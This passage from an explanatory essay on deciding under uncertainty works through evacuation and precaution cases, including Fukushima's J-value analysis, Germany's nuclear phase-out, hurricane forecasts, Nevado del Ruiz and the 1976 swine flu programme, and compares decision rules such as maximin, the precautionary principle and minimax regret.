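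Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, developed the J-value (J for judgement) to answer such questions. *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value* (Thomas and Waddington, 2019) defines it as the actual cost of a safety measure divided by the most it would be reasonable to spend. A J above 1 means the measure costs too much.

To find the reasonable maximum, they use a life-quality index, which rises with both life expectancy and the satisfaction that income brings. A simple version is:

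Q = X × G^q

X is remaining life expectancy and G is annual income. The exponent q, between 0 and 1, reflects how much people gain from extra income. A lower q means income matters less compared with longer life. Spending on safety raises X and lowers G. For small changes, the two effects balance when the percentage gain in life expectancy equals q times the percentage loss of income, which makes an extra year of life worth G/q.

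With an income of $40,000 and q at 0.2, a year of life is worth $200,000, and three months are worth $50,000. If relocation costs $100,000 per person and adds three months of life, J is 2 and people should stay. If q is 0.1, the three months are worth $100,000, J is 1, and relocation is just justified.

Waddington, Thomas and colleagues applied the full method to Fukushima and Chernobyl in 2017. They found it difficult to justify relocating anyone from Fukushima, according to the University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident*. The government had moved out 111,000 people, and about 85,000 had not returned four and a half years later. In an article on the university's blog, *Evacuating a nuclear disaster area is (usually) a waste of time*, Thomas estimates the average gain from leaving at about three months of life, less than the four and a half months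 the average Londoner loses to air pollution.

For Chernobyl, where the 1986 accident released far more radiation, the method supported moving the 31,000 people who would otherwise have lost at least nine months of life expectancy. The number rises to 72,000 if whole communities move whenever 5% of their residents would lose that much. The Soviet authorities moved 116,000 people in 1986 and some 220,000 more from 1990. Of those moved from 1990, the 900 at greatest risk would have lost only three months by staying.

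An average loss of three months can mean a much larger loss for a few people. Thomas says that people who develop a radiation-induced cancer lose about 20 years each, so a three-month average means that about one person in eighty would develop one. Thomas calls the number of such deaths very small, but a parent deciding whether to take children back might disagree.

Michael Spackman, an economist who reviewed the method for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, objected to its foundations. In *Review of the J-value literature*, he accepts that the method draws on real data about income, life expectancy and the choice between work and leisure, but says that turning those data into the value people place on avoiding an early death takes "very strong assumptions about human perceptions and behaviour". He preferred the method the British government already used, which asks people what they would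 pay to reduce a risk. Thomas and Waddington reply that the official British figure came from a 1997 survey of only 167 people, and that its designers' own data discredit it. A small survey is a poor basis for national policy, but the J-value is not "fully objective", as Thomas and Waddington call it, because halving q can turn a rejection into an approval.

Michael Jones-Lee and Susan Chilton, who helped to design that survey, objected more specifically that people would not necessarily prefer the risk reduction that adds the most life expectancy. A 40-year-old in Britain has roughly a 14 in 10,000 chance of dying within the year, and an 80-year-old has about a 660 in 10,000 chance. Halving the risk at 80 would add about six times as much to the 40-year-old's life expectancy as halving the present risk. Thomas and Waddington answer that removing the much larger risk would cost far more,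 and that their equations can handle a risk that changes over time. Neither answer shows that people value equal gains in life expectancy equally, regardless of when they face the risk.

This criticism would not justify the relocation. Radiation causes most of its cancers years after exposure, so if people care more about immediate dangers, moving them away from Fukushima was worth even less than the J-value indicates. Special dread of radiation, or special concern for children, would make it worth more. Oka separately divided the cost of the Fukushima protection measures by the years of life they saved, without using a life-quality index. Most of the measures cost more than 100 million yen (roughly $1 million) per year of life saved, and some reached a billion yen.

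None of this shows that the order of 12 March was wrong. Thomas told reporters that the relocation "did more harm than good", but added in The Japan Times' *Fukushima evacuations were not worth the money, study says* (2016) that this was a judgement made with hindsight and that the team did not blame the authorities. Decisions made in the following years are harder to defend, because officials had measurements by then.

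### Switching off the other reactors

Fukushima also led governments to close reactors that had not failed. In Japan all nuclear power stations stopped, and fossil fuels replaced them. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and more of them died during very cold weather, when heating protects health. The design treats the price rise as exogenous, meaning that changes in people's health or demand for heating did not cause it. One possible weakness is that Japan also urged households to save electricity after the disaster, and some may have turned down the heating for that reason. Any resulting deaths would still count as harm from the shutdown, but higher prices would not have caused them.

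An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimates that higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident itself. This comparison doesn't show whether the shutdown was right, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The closures reduced the chance of another accident, so the cold-weather deaths have to be weighed against that reduction multiplied by the number of deaths a second accident would cause.

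In 2011 Germany, half a world away from the tsunami, immediately closed almost half of its nuclear plants and set 2022 as the deadline for closing the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate the effects of the closures. They found that coal-fired power and net imports of electricity replaced most of the lost output. Burning more coal adds pollution to the air that people nearby breathe.

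In their 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from air pollution deaths. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives*, a 2020 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes their figure of 1,100 excess deaths a year. Dividing the cost of the deaths by that figure gives at least $7.6 million per death, so anyone who values a life at less will get a smaller total. The published version of the paper gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

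Suppose the closures removed all risk of an accident that would cost €500 billion. By the threshold formula, closures that cost €3 billion a year are justified only if the plants would otherwise have had more than a 0.6% chance of such an accident each year. At €8 billion a year, the threshold is 1.6%. These rates equal one catastrophe every 60 to 170 years from one country's closed plants. If the accident would cost €2 trillion, the threshold falls to between 0.15% and 0.4%. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly to think the phase-out worthwhile. Their case is weaker at €3 billion a year than it was at $12 billion, but those who defend the closures still need to say what probability they have in mind.

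On the published figures, closing the reactors for only a week costs roughly €60 million to €150 million. A few weeks of inspections after a disaster elsewhere might be worth the cost for what engineers could learn.

### When a justified step goes on too long

The same is true of the town in the running example. Suppose its original 50 consisted of 30 to move everyone and 10 for each of two weeks away. The fifteen deaths, which add another 30, happen during the move. If residents stay away for twelve weeks, the total is 30 + 30 + 120 = 180, and the threshold is 180/800, or 22.5%. A forecast of 15% would justify leaving for two weeks, where the threshold is 10%, but not committing to twelve.

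The town can decide week by week whether to stay away. Once everyone is out, the harm of the move is done, and returning will not bring back the fifteen who died. Another week away does a further harm of 10, but would save 800 if the disaster came that week. Staying away is therefore worthwhile while the chance of disaster that week is above 10/800, or 1.25%.

Suppose the chance is 8% in the first week and halves each week as long as nothing happens. Staying away is justified in the second week, at 4%, and the third, at 2%, but not in the fourth, at 1%. Over three weeks the evacuation costs 90 and prevents an expected loss of about 108, so leaving was right. Over twelve weeks it costs 180 and prevents about 121, so the nine extra weeks make the evacuation cost more than it prevents, even though leaving was the right decision on the first day. A restart rule, such as going home when the weekly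 chance falls below 1.25%, would prevent this. The town might reasonably wait a little longer if it expected to leave again soon, because a second move would cost another 60 in money and lives.

Displacement does not end when officials lift an evacuation order. By March 2020 Japan had lifted all its evacuation orders outside the most restricted areas, according to the Ministry of the Environment. But *Forgetting Fukushima*, a report by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites government figures showing that only 23% of people from nine formerly off-limits areas had returned by March 2019. In an official survey, 61.5% of residents of the town of Futaba said they would not go back. After eight years many evacuees had jobs and schools elsewhere, and returning would have uprooted them again.

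## Acting now or waiting for a better forecast

A town can decide each day whether to leave, just as it can decide each week whether to stay away. The one-shot threshold formula leaves out this daily choice. Waiting a day usually brings a better forecast but leaves less time to use it.

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about wild land, as Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher did in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a dam would bring a benefit of 10 but flood a valley. The valley is equally likely to turn out to be worth 18 or nothing, so its average value is 9, and building now looks slightly better than keeping the valley. But suppose a year's delay would cost 1 and reveal the valley's value. The builders could then keep the valley if it is worth 18 and build the dam if it is worth nothing. They would gain 13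 on average after the cost of the delay, compared with 10 from building now. The value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives is called option value.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will take the irreversible step too often, even if they do not mind risk. According to an OECD text on cost-benefit analysis, this argument for waiting applies only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Waiting for next week's forecast therefore has no benefit if it will be no better than today's.

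### A second forecast for the town

The town in the running example can pay 50 to prevent 80% of a loss of 1,000. Suppose the forecast gives the disaster a 10% chance. A better forecast is coming, but when it arrives the town will have time to prevent only 60% of the loss.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never act | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 |
| Act now | 50 + 0.1 × 200 = 70 |
| Wait for a perfect forecast, then act if the disaster is coming | 0.1 × (50 + 400) = 45 |

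At 10%, the one-shot rule favours acting, since the threshold is 6.25%. But waiting is cheaper still, by 25. If e is the precaution's effectiveness now and e′ its effectiveness later, waiting for a perfect forecast costs less than acting now when:

(1 − p)C > p(e − e′)L

The left side, the expected saving from not paying for false alarms, is 0.9 × 50 = 45. The right side, the expected extra damage from acting late, is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20. The two sides are equal when p is 20%, so the prospect of a perfect forecast raises the threshold for acting now from 6.25% to 20%.

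Waiting is better than acting now only if the late precaution works well enough. At a 10% probability, the two choices are equally good when the late precaution is 35% effective. If it is less effective than that, the town should act now, even though the alarm will be false nine times out of ten.

Real forecasts are imperfect. Suppose the later one gives an alarm before 90% of disasters, and also on 10% of the occasions when no disaster is coming. The town will hear an alarm 18% of the time, and half of those alarms will be false. Paying for the precaution after each alarm costs 9 on average. Damage from disasters that the town acts against late adds 36, and damage from those it misses adds 10. The total is 55, which is still less than the cost of acting now. For waiting to cost less, the late precaution has to be at least 43% effective with this forecast, compared with 35% with a perfect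 one.

If the later forecast catches only 70% of disasters and gives a false alarm 30% of the time, waiting costs 75 and the town should act now. Missed disasters account for 30 of that cost, and false alarms for only 13.5. An official considering a delay should therefore ask how often the later forecast would miss a disaster, as well as how many false alarms it would avoid.

### Evacuating factories near a reactor

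Pauwels, Van De Walle and colleagues (2000), in *The implications of irreversibility in emergency response decisions*, built a two-period model for an industrial area threatened by a nuclear accident. Officials can evacuate in the first period, or wait for more information and choose again in the second. In the model, officials who treat evacuation as "now or never" can make the wrong decision, sometimes evacuating too readily, because they give no value to being able to respond to later news. Pauwels and colleagues varied the model's parameters to check that the result did not depend on one set of numbers.

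Acting early can do unusually great harm in industrial areas, because stopping production can cause large economic losses and create new dangers for workers and the environment. International bodies publish general intervention levels, the radiation doses at which they recommend protective measures. Pauwels, Hardeman and Soudan (1999) argue in *Radiological protective measures in highly industrialized areas* that the right levels for evacuating industrial areas might be higher than the general ones. They also favor shorter evacuations there, and they apply the same reasoning to sheltering indoors if it means shutting down the plant.

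An expensive shutdown would raise the threshold for acting even if officials had only one chance to decide. The option to wait is a separate reason to delay, and it applies only if they can learn more about the accident while the workers still have time to leave.

Gaudard and Romerio (2014), in *Natural hazard risk in the case of an emergency*, give an example in which the option to wait reverses the decision. An evacuation costs $3 million, and the event would do $10 million of damage. The event has a 45% chance of happening, well above the 30% threshold, so officials who had to decide once would evacuate. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the alert level rises. If it does, the event has a 90% chance of happening, and if it does not, the danger is over. Evacuating after the alert rises still prevents all but $1 million of the damage. Waiting then costs 0.5 × (3 + 0.9 × 1), or $1.95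 million on average, which is less than the $3 million cost of evacuating immediately.

Officials could also clear the most dangerous zone now for $1 million and pay another $2.5 million to clear the rest if the alert rises. This staged plan prevents all the damage but costs $2.25 million on average, which makes it slightly worse than waiting. If a late evacuation left $2 million of damage instead of $1 million, waiting would cost $2.4 million and the staged plan would be the best of the three.

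Gaudard and Romerio value the option to wait at $2.55 million, the amount it saves compared with doing nothing. It saves $1.05 million compared with evacuating immediately. If an immediate evacuation needs no special preparation, officials should pay at most $1.05 million for the monitoring and standby crews that make a later evacuation possible.

They then consider an imaginary volcano whose activity rises or falls one level at a time. The cheapest plan is to evacuate only when activity is one level below an eruption, which works because this volcano cannot skip a level. La Soufrière could skip levels, at least on the scale of hours, since its explosion of 8 July 1976 came without immediate warning.

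### Lead time and hurricane tracks

Hurricane forecasts get much more precise as a storm approaches. The US National Hurricane Center's maps show circles that should contain the storm's centre about two times out of three. *Roads or Radar* (Kim and Bickel, 2008) gives the circle's radius for the 2007 season as 179 nautical miles for a forecast three days ahead, 124 for two days and 69 for one. The paper treats the chance of a hit as roughly proportional to the target's area divided by the circle's area. By that rule, a town that stays inside the circle has about twice the chance of a hit when the storm is two days away as when it is three days away.

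A large city often cannot wait for a more precise forecast. Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, used historical tracks to build a random model of how Atlantic hurricanes move, and combined it with the time it typically takes to get everyone out. She found that if officials want to miss no more than 10% of the hurricanes that strike, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms. In some places the share is above 90%.

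If 76% of evacuations were false alarms, then for every ten hurricanes that hit, officials would evacuate ahead of nine and also order about 28 evacuations for storms that went elsewhere. At 90%, they would order 81 false alarms. A share of 76% could come from sensible decisions, even though residents might reasonably call it a terrible record, because the town in the running example breaks even at fifteen false alarms in sixteen evacuations if it has only one chance to act.

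Regnier estimates that deciding 48 hours ahead instead of 72 would save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs for major population centres. Officials would see more storms turn away before they had to order an evacuation. The estimate assumes that each evacuation covers 460 miles of coastline, according to Kim and Bickel, so the savings would be lower if officials ordered smaller evacuations.

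About two days before Hurricane Rita made landfall, computer models shifted its predicted track away from Houston. If Houston had needed only one day to evacuate, officials would have seen that shift before having to decide, and might have avoided most of the deaths on the road.

In the 2007 version of *Roads or Radar*, Kim and Bickel calculate how long officials should wait before evacuating a city that a storm may hit. Officials receive up to thirty forecasts, six hours apart, each predicting either a hit or a miss. After each one they can evacuate, ignore the storm or wait for the next forecast. Evacuating costs 1, and a hit on a city that has not evacuated costs 5. Evacuating at the start prevents the whole loss, but the share prevented falls steadily to zero as officials wait. The initial chance of a hit is one in six.

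An official with only one chance to decide would ignore this storm, because the probability of a hit is below the starting threshold of 20%. Ignoring it costs 0.83 on average, while waiting and responding to the forecasts costs 0.485. A single prediction of a hit raises the probability to 55%, and officials should then evacuate. Waiting for information is therefore different from dismissing the danger, because it leads to evacuations that the one-shot rule would have rejected.

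In this example, waiting is never the best choice after the twelfth forecast. In the last 36 hours, an evacuation prevents no more damage than it costs, even if a hit is certain. Faster evacuation moves these limits. In a variant where the loss rises steeply near the end, doubling the speed lets officials wait another day, until the twenty-second forecast instead of the eighteenth.

The model has an obvious weakness, which Kim and Bickel partly acknowledge. Its forecasts predict only a hit or a miss, and each one counts equally as evidence, whereas real forecasts contain much more information and become more reliable as the storm approaches. If the model's forecasts also became more reliable over time, officials would have more reason to wait, as long as the roads could still handle a late evacuation.

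### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Waiting has also ended in disaster. Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, showed signs of unrest for about a year before it erupted on 13 November 1985. Many officials doubted the danger until a steam explosion that September. The authorities then worked hard to prepare, and scientists drew a hazard map showing that the town of Armero was at risk from lahars, fast flows of mud and debris.

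In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, Voight (1990) concludes that the government acted responsibly on the whole but was unwilling to accept the economic losses or political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm. He calls the catastrophe "a calculated risk" because scientists had foreseen the hazard but could not promise a reliable last-minute warning, although he also blames misjudgement, indecision and bureaucratic shortsightedness.

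The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) reconstructs the last day. At about 3 p.m. a steam explosion sent up a column of ash. Within about an hour the regional civil defence director had heard about it, and the regional head of the geological service had recommended preparing to evacuate. An emergency committee met at 5 p.m. and listed Armero among the towns to prepare. By some accounts the Red Cross ordered an evacuation by radio at about 7.30 p.m. Meanwhile, people in Armero reportedly heard reassuring messages on the radio and from a priest at evening mass.

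The main eruption began a few minutes after nine and melted part of the ice cap. At about 9.45 the civil defence director tried to radio Armero to order everyone out but could not get through. Other people did, and by about 10.30 an official in another town was advising a colleague in Armero to leave. The mud arrived some time after eleven and killed an estimated 22,000 people there. Another mudflow killed as many as 1,800 near Chinchiná, according to the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991).

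Local officials may have had up to an hour and three-quarters to sound a general alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. So fear of a false alarm helps to explain why nobody had moved the town in advance, but not why so few people left after the volcano erupted. A storm had cut the electricity, and many people were asleep. The mayor reportedly thought mud moved slowly and would leave plenty of time. Officials had not yet decided how to warn the public, and a meeting to discuss it was due on 15 November.

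In theory, then, waiting at home could have worked, since the warning time was longer than the walk. But Armero lacked a way to turn a warning into an evacuation. Suppose the town in the running example will get a perfect late forecast, but the warning may not reach people or they may not act on it. At a 10% probability of disaster, waiting beats acting now only if the warning has at least a 55% chance of working. Armero's chance was very likely well below that on a stormy night without a tested plan.

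The government could have moved people early, or let them stay and paid for sirens, backup radios and drills. It did too little of either before the eruption. A false alarm would have had some value here too, as a rehearsal that revealed the failures before anyone died because of them.

### When both choices are irreversible

Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting because building on wild land is irreversible, while land left wild can still be built on later. In an emergency, however, people can die whether they evacuate or stay.

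In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that regulators should be willing to pay to keep their options open when they face an irreversible harm they do not yet understand well. But he also points out that precautions use up resources that people cannot recover, so irreversibility alone does not show that regulators should act. Limits on greenhouse gases are a standard example of this difficulty, and a pause in AI development raises it too. In *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (1998), Ha-Duong weighs the risk of needing much harsher climate policy later against the risk of locking money into policies that prove too cautious.

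In the running example, both sides of the inequality for waiting can include irreversible harm, so irreversibility alone does not determine which side is larger. If the evacuation also kills fifteen people, C rises from 50 to 80, and at a 10% probability the advantage of waiting grows from 25 to 52. If the evacuation kills nobody but a late one would prevent only 20% of the loss, acting now is better by 15.

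*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), by Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, examines whether people should be more careful today if they expect to learn more from science later. In its model, people consume something whose harm builds up over time, and later learn how serious the harm is. Expecting to learn this has two opposite effects. People can take more risk now because they will be able to adjust later. But bad news would force them to cut back sharply, and being careful now would make that less painful.

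Which effect is larger depends on people's preferences. Suppose the satisfaction from consuming an amount c is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means a stronger dislike of risk. If there is no limit on how far people can cut back later, the prospect of better information calls for more caution today only if γ is below 1. Economists often use values above 1, for which the prospect of better information calls for less caution. If people cannot undo harm that has already built up, they have a further reason for caution, and the total effect can be either more or less caution today.

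*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that Henry's case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it fails if people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. The case holds whenever information becomes more valuable as people have more freedom to use it. An official can apply a rough version of that test by asking what the town could do with tomorrow's forecast if it waited, and what it could do if everyone had already left.

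### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests identified a swine virus that scientists thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. Thirteen soldiers had confirmed cases, and blood tests suggested that about 230 had caught the virus. The virus could clearly spread between people, but nobody had found it spreading outside the base.

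David Sencer, who headed the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole population. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March and asked Congress for $135 million. The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, later commissioned a review from the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) found that the experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%, but Ford received no such number. In a note to the budget office, his health secretary had turned the possibility into a projection of a million American deaths that year, much as the "might" had been lost from Britain's bombing estimates.

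The government could instead have made the vaccine, stored it and started injecting people only if the virus reappeared. Manufacturers grew the virus in hens' eggs and needed months to produce enough vaccine, so production could not wait for a better forecast, though vaccination could. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, supported the programme at first but came to favour stockpiling.

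Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that influenza could cross the country within weeks, and that a vaccine takes about two weeks to protect the person who receives it. The programme's pace supported their argument, since it took eleven weeks to vaccinate a little over 40 million people, about a fifth of the population. If the virus had spread quickly, stockpiled vaccine would have reached many people too late.

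Vaccination did not begin until 1 October, partly because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers until Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. By then the Southern Hemisphere's winter had passed without a swine flu epidemic. The delay had given officials the better forecast they could have waited for by stockpiling the vaccine, but they went ahead with the original plan.

In late autumn, doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome among vaccinated people. In this condition, the immune system attacks the nerves, causing weakness or paralysis that is usually temporary but sometimes fatal. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and the pandemic never came. Later research put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 400 extra cases.

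These cases do not by themselves show that vaccinating at once was wrong. At the same rate, vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 2,000 cases and, if 5% of those patients died, 100 deaths. A pandemic might have killed 30,000 more people under the stockpile plan, because many injections would have come too late. In that case, counting deaths alone, immediate vaccination was justified if the chance of a pandemic was above about one in 300. The experts' estimates in March were all well above that. The chance that mattered, though, was the one in October, when there was finally enough vaccine to inject and the virus had not reappeared for months. It was surely lower by then, but nobody had put a figure on it.

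Nobody knew in March that the vaccine would cause this harm, either. A new product given to tens of millions of healthy people may have side effects too rare for trials to detect, which is a reason to value waiting even when the known drawbacks of acting are small.

Neustadt and Fineberg criticised the officials for deciding more in March than they had to. Ordering the vaccine left the government free to vaccinate or not, but it tied the order to a promise to vaccinate everyone. It also failed to state in advance what evidence would lead it to reconsider, so each month without an outbreak passed with no formal decision on whether to continue.

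## Choosing when the probability is disputed

On Guadeloupe in 1976, Tazieff put the chance of an eruption within days at almost zero. A month later, Tomblin's figures implied a 12.5% chance of a large eruption. The threshold formula requires a single probability, and nobody could tell the prefect whose estimate to use.

Sometimes the dispute does not matter because every estimate leads to the same decision. The town in the running example pays 50 to prevent 80% of a loss of 1,000, so it should act at any probability above 6.25%. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 40%, the town should act whichever of them is right. Likewise, the experts disagreed about swine flu in March 1976, but all their estimates were above the threshold for vaccinating at once.

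Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases where officials can place a probability within a range but cannot say where in the range it falls. He suggests looking for a choice that is right across the whole range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting even if nobody can say which benefit figure is more likely.

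### Expected cost over a range of probabilities

Suppose the town's forecasters agree only that the chance of disaster is between 2% and 15%. At 2%, the average cost is 54 if the town acts and 20 if it never acts. At 15%, acting costs 80 on average and never acting costs 150. The threshold lies inside the range, so the dispute now affects which choice has the lower average cost.

A cautious town could judge each option at the probability that makes that option look worst. Acting then costs 80 and never acting costs 150, so the town acts. Statisticians call this rule Γ-maximin (Manski 2019, *Econometrics For Decision Making*).

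A third option can make the dispute irrelevant again. If the town can wait for a perfect forecast and still prevent 60% of the loss, waiting is the cheapest choice at every probability below 20%, including both disputed figures, 2% and 15%.

If the range is 10% to 30%, waiting has the lowest expected cost in the lower half and acting has the lowest in the upper half. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses a rule for such cases from the philosopher Isaac Levi. An option is admissible if it has the best expected result at some probability in the range. Acting and waiting are both admissible here, but never acting is not. The town can then choose the admissible option with the least bad worst result, which is acting, because it costs at most 250 and waiting could cost 450. Critics find Levi's test too permissive, and a wide range does make many options admissible.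 But when one option has the best expected result at every probability in the range, this approach selects it, even if another option has a less bad worst result.

### Maximin

If the forecasters cannot agree on any limits, the range of probabilities is 0 to 100%. Judging each option at its worst probability is then the same as maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. The town's worst case is 250 if it acts, 450 if it waits and 1,000 if it never acts, so under maximin the town acts.

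When the only options are acting and never acting, maximin leads to the same choice as the expected-cost rule with the chance of disaster set at 100%. Under maximin, the town would pay 790 for a precaution that prevents 800 of damage, because 790 plus the remaining damage of 200 comes to 990, which is less than the 1,000 it would lose without the precaution. If the true chance were 2%, the town's average total cost would be 794 with the precaution and 20 without it.

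The statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" in 1951, and complained that in some cases no amount of evidence would change the choice of someone following it. Manski confirms this for medical trials, where a doctor choosing treatments by maximin would ignore the results. On Guadeloupe, a prefect following maximin could not have sent people home after learning that the August ash contained no fresh glass, because an eruption was still possible.

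Precautions have worst cases too. If there is a remote chance that the town's precaution fails completely, the worst case of acting is 1,050, the full loss plus the cost of the precaution, while the worst case of never acting is still 1,000. Under maximin the town then does nothing, however small the chance of failure.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* works through a similar example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake is dying, and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it, or whether the lake will recover or die regardless of treatment. The lake's death counts as a loss of 12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as a loss of 5. The worst case is a loss of 17 with treatment and 12 without, so the maximin choice is to leave the lake untreated.

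The killing of Britain's pets in 1939 also fits maximin, which is a troubling result for the rule. Suppose an owner counted a painless death for the dog as a loss of 10 and a painful death in an air raid as a loss of 12. The worst outcome of keeping the dog is a loss of 12 and the worst outcome of having it killed is a loss of 10, so an owner following maximin has it killed. The rule gives no weight to the years the dog might otherwise have lived.

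### Gardiner's conditions

Few people defend maximin for every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that it is reasonable when four conditions hold:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results.
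4. The dangers under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner uses buying insurance as an everyday example of the rule. He also applies the rule to climate change, arguing that the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable compared with a possible catastrophe.

The second condition excludes many of the precautions in this history. The people of Basse-Terre cared a lot about the income they lost in 1976, and the nursing-home residents of Minamisoma risked dying if they were moved. Sunstein says the advice to avoid catastrophe is close to trivial when people lose almost nothing by following it. When they would lose a lot, Gardiner's argument no longer applies. A society that spent money to eliminate every catastrophe of unknown probability might also have none left to prevent a less severe disaster with a 90% chance of happening.

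Sunstein rejects the common complaint that maximin assumes an infinite aversion to risk. It presupposes known probabilities, and under Gardiner's first condition there are none. Milton Friedman and others denied that such situations exist, arguing that people's choices can always reveal the probabilities they act on. Sunstein answers that being able to get a number from anybody does not make it reasonable to rely on that number. He nevertheless thinks that regulators seldom face complete ignorance and can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

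Without the fourth condition, which tests whether a danger is realistic, an official following maximin would empty the red zone today and never let anyone return. An eruption is possible on any day, and on the Vesuvius figures an evacuation costs €8,000 per person and would save €80,000 per person if one occurred. Hopster reports that writers on precaution all seem to agree on such a test. But Sunstein observes that calling a danger unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability. An official who cannot say whether the chance is above or below one in a million therefore cannot apply the fourth condition either.

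*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case: nobody can give precise probabilities, and bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. The first reason weakens as forecasts improve, but the second would justify caution even if Tazieff and Tomblin had agreed.

### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties express similar ideas through a precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference. It says that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people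 should take precautions even if science has not fully established the causes, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof.

A town that acts at a 10% probability because its threshold is 6.25% already complies with the Rio wording. Sunstein has called such weak versions of the precautionary principle trivial. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that they exclude any decision rule that leads to inaction whenever probabilities are missing. This restriction matters because governments have often used a lack of proof as a reason to delay, as they did with asbestos.

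Strong versions of the precautionary principle have the same problem that maximin had with the lake. If any possible threat to health requires a precaution, and the precaution also threatens health, then the principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", as Sunstein wrote in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*. Defenders answer that most versions cover only serious dangers, and that the harms of acting and not acting are rarely equal. That answer may work for asbestos, but it is less help to a nursing home near a damaged reactor, where the staff would still have to estimate both harms, and where moving residents in a hurry turned out to be much more harmful than staying.

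The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is also inconsistent with ordinary trade-offs. One version of it says that when two options could both end in catastrophe, nobody may choose the one that is sufficiently more likely to. Yet most people think a large enough benefit can sometimes justify a somewhat higher risk. Critics replied that Peterson had assumed people can compare all outcomes, including catastrophes, on one scale. Stewart proves that the conflict remains without that assumption. Allowing even one such trade-off contradicts the principle, so its supporters must forbid them all or accept a weaker rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, suggests looking instead at the varied precautions that navigators use, which do not reduce to one principle.

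### Minimax regret

Savage discussed a less pessimistic rule in 1951. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. For the town, the figures are:

| Choice | Cost if disaster comes | Cost if it does not | Regret if disaster comes | Regret if it does not | Largest regret | Expected cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 250 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
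| Wait for a perfect forecast | 450 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 45 |
| Never act | 1,000 | 0 | 750 | 0 | 750 | 100 |

Leave out waiting for the moment. Acting has a maximum regret of 50 and never acting has one of 750, so the town acts.

With only these two options, minimax regret always gives the same answer as the expected-cost rule at a probability of one half. If no disaster comes, the regret from acting is the cost of the precaution, C. If the disaster comes, the regret from never acting is the saving the town missed, eL − C. Under minimax regret, the town therefore acts when:

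C < eL − C

Adding C to both sides and dividing by 2eL gives C/(eL) < 1/2. The expected-cost rule is to act when C/(eL) < p, which is the same condition if p = 1/2. Both rules reject a precaution that costs more than it could save.

So a town that uses minimax regret to avoid guessing a probability makes the same choice as one that guesses 50%. Some economists openly recommend that guess, citing the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about them. Sunstein calls the principle arbitrary. For hurricanes, eruptions and pandemics, 50% is also usually far too high.

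Minimax regret avoids some of maximin's excesses. The town would reject the precaution that costs 790 to save 800, because acting has a maximum regret of 790, against 10 for never acting. The dog would be spared, because killing it has a maximum regret of 10, against 2 for keeping it. At the lake, the rule favours adding the iron acetate, which has a maximum regret of 5, against 7 for doing nothing. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a version of precaution because it gives some weight to the benefits people give up. Hansson prefers maximin because, in his view, taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcome.

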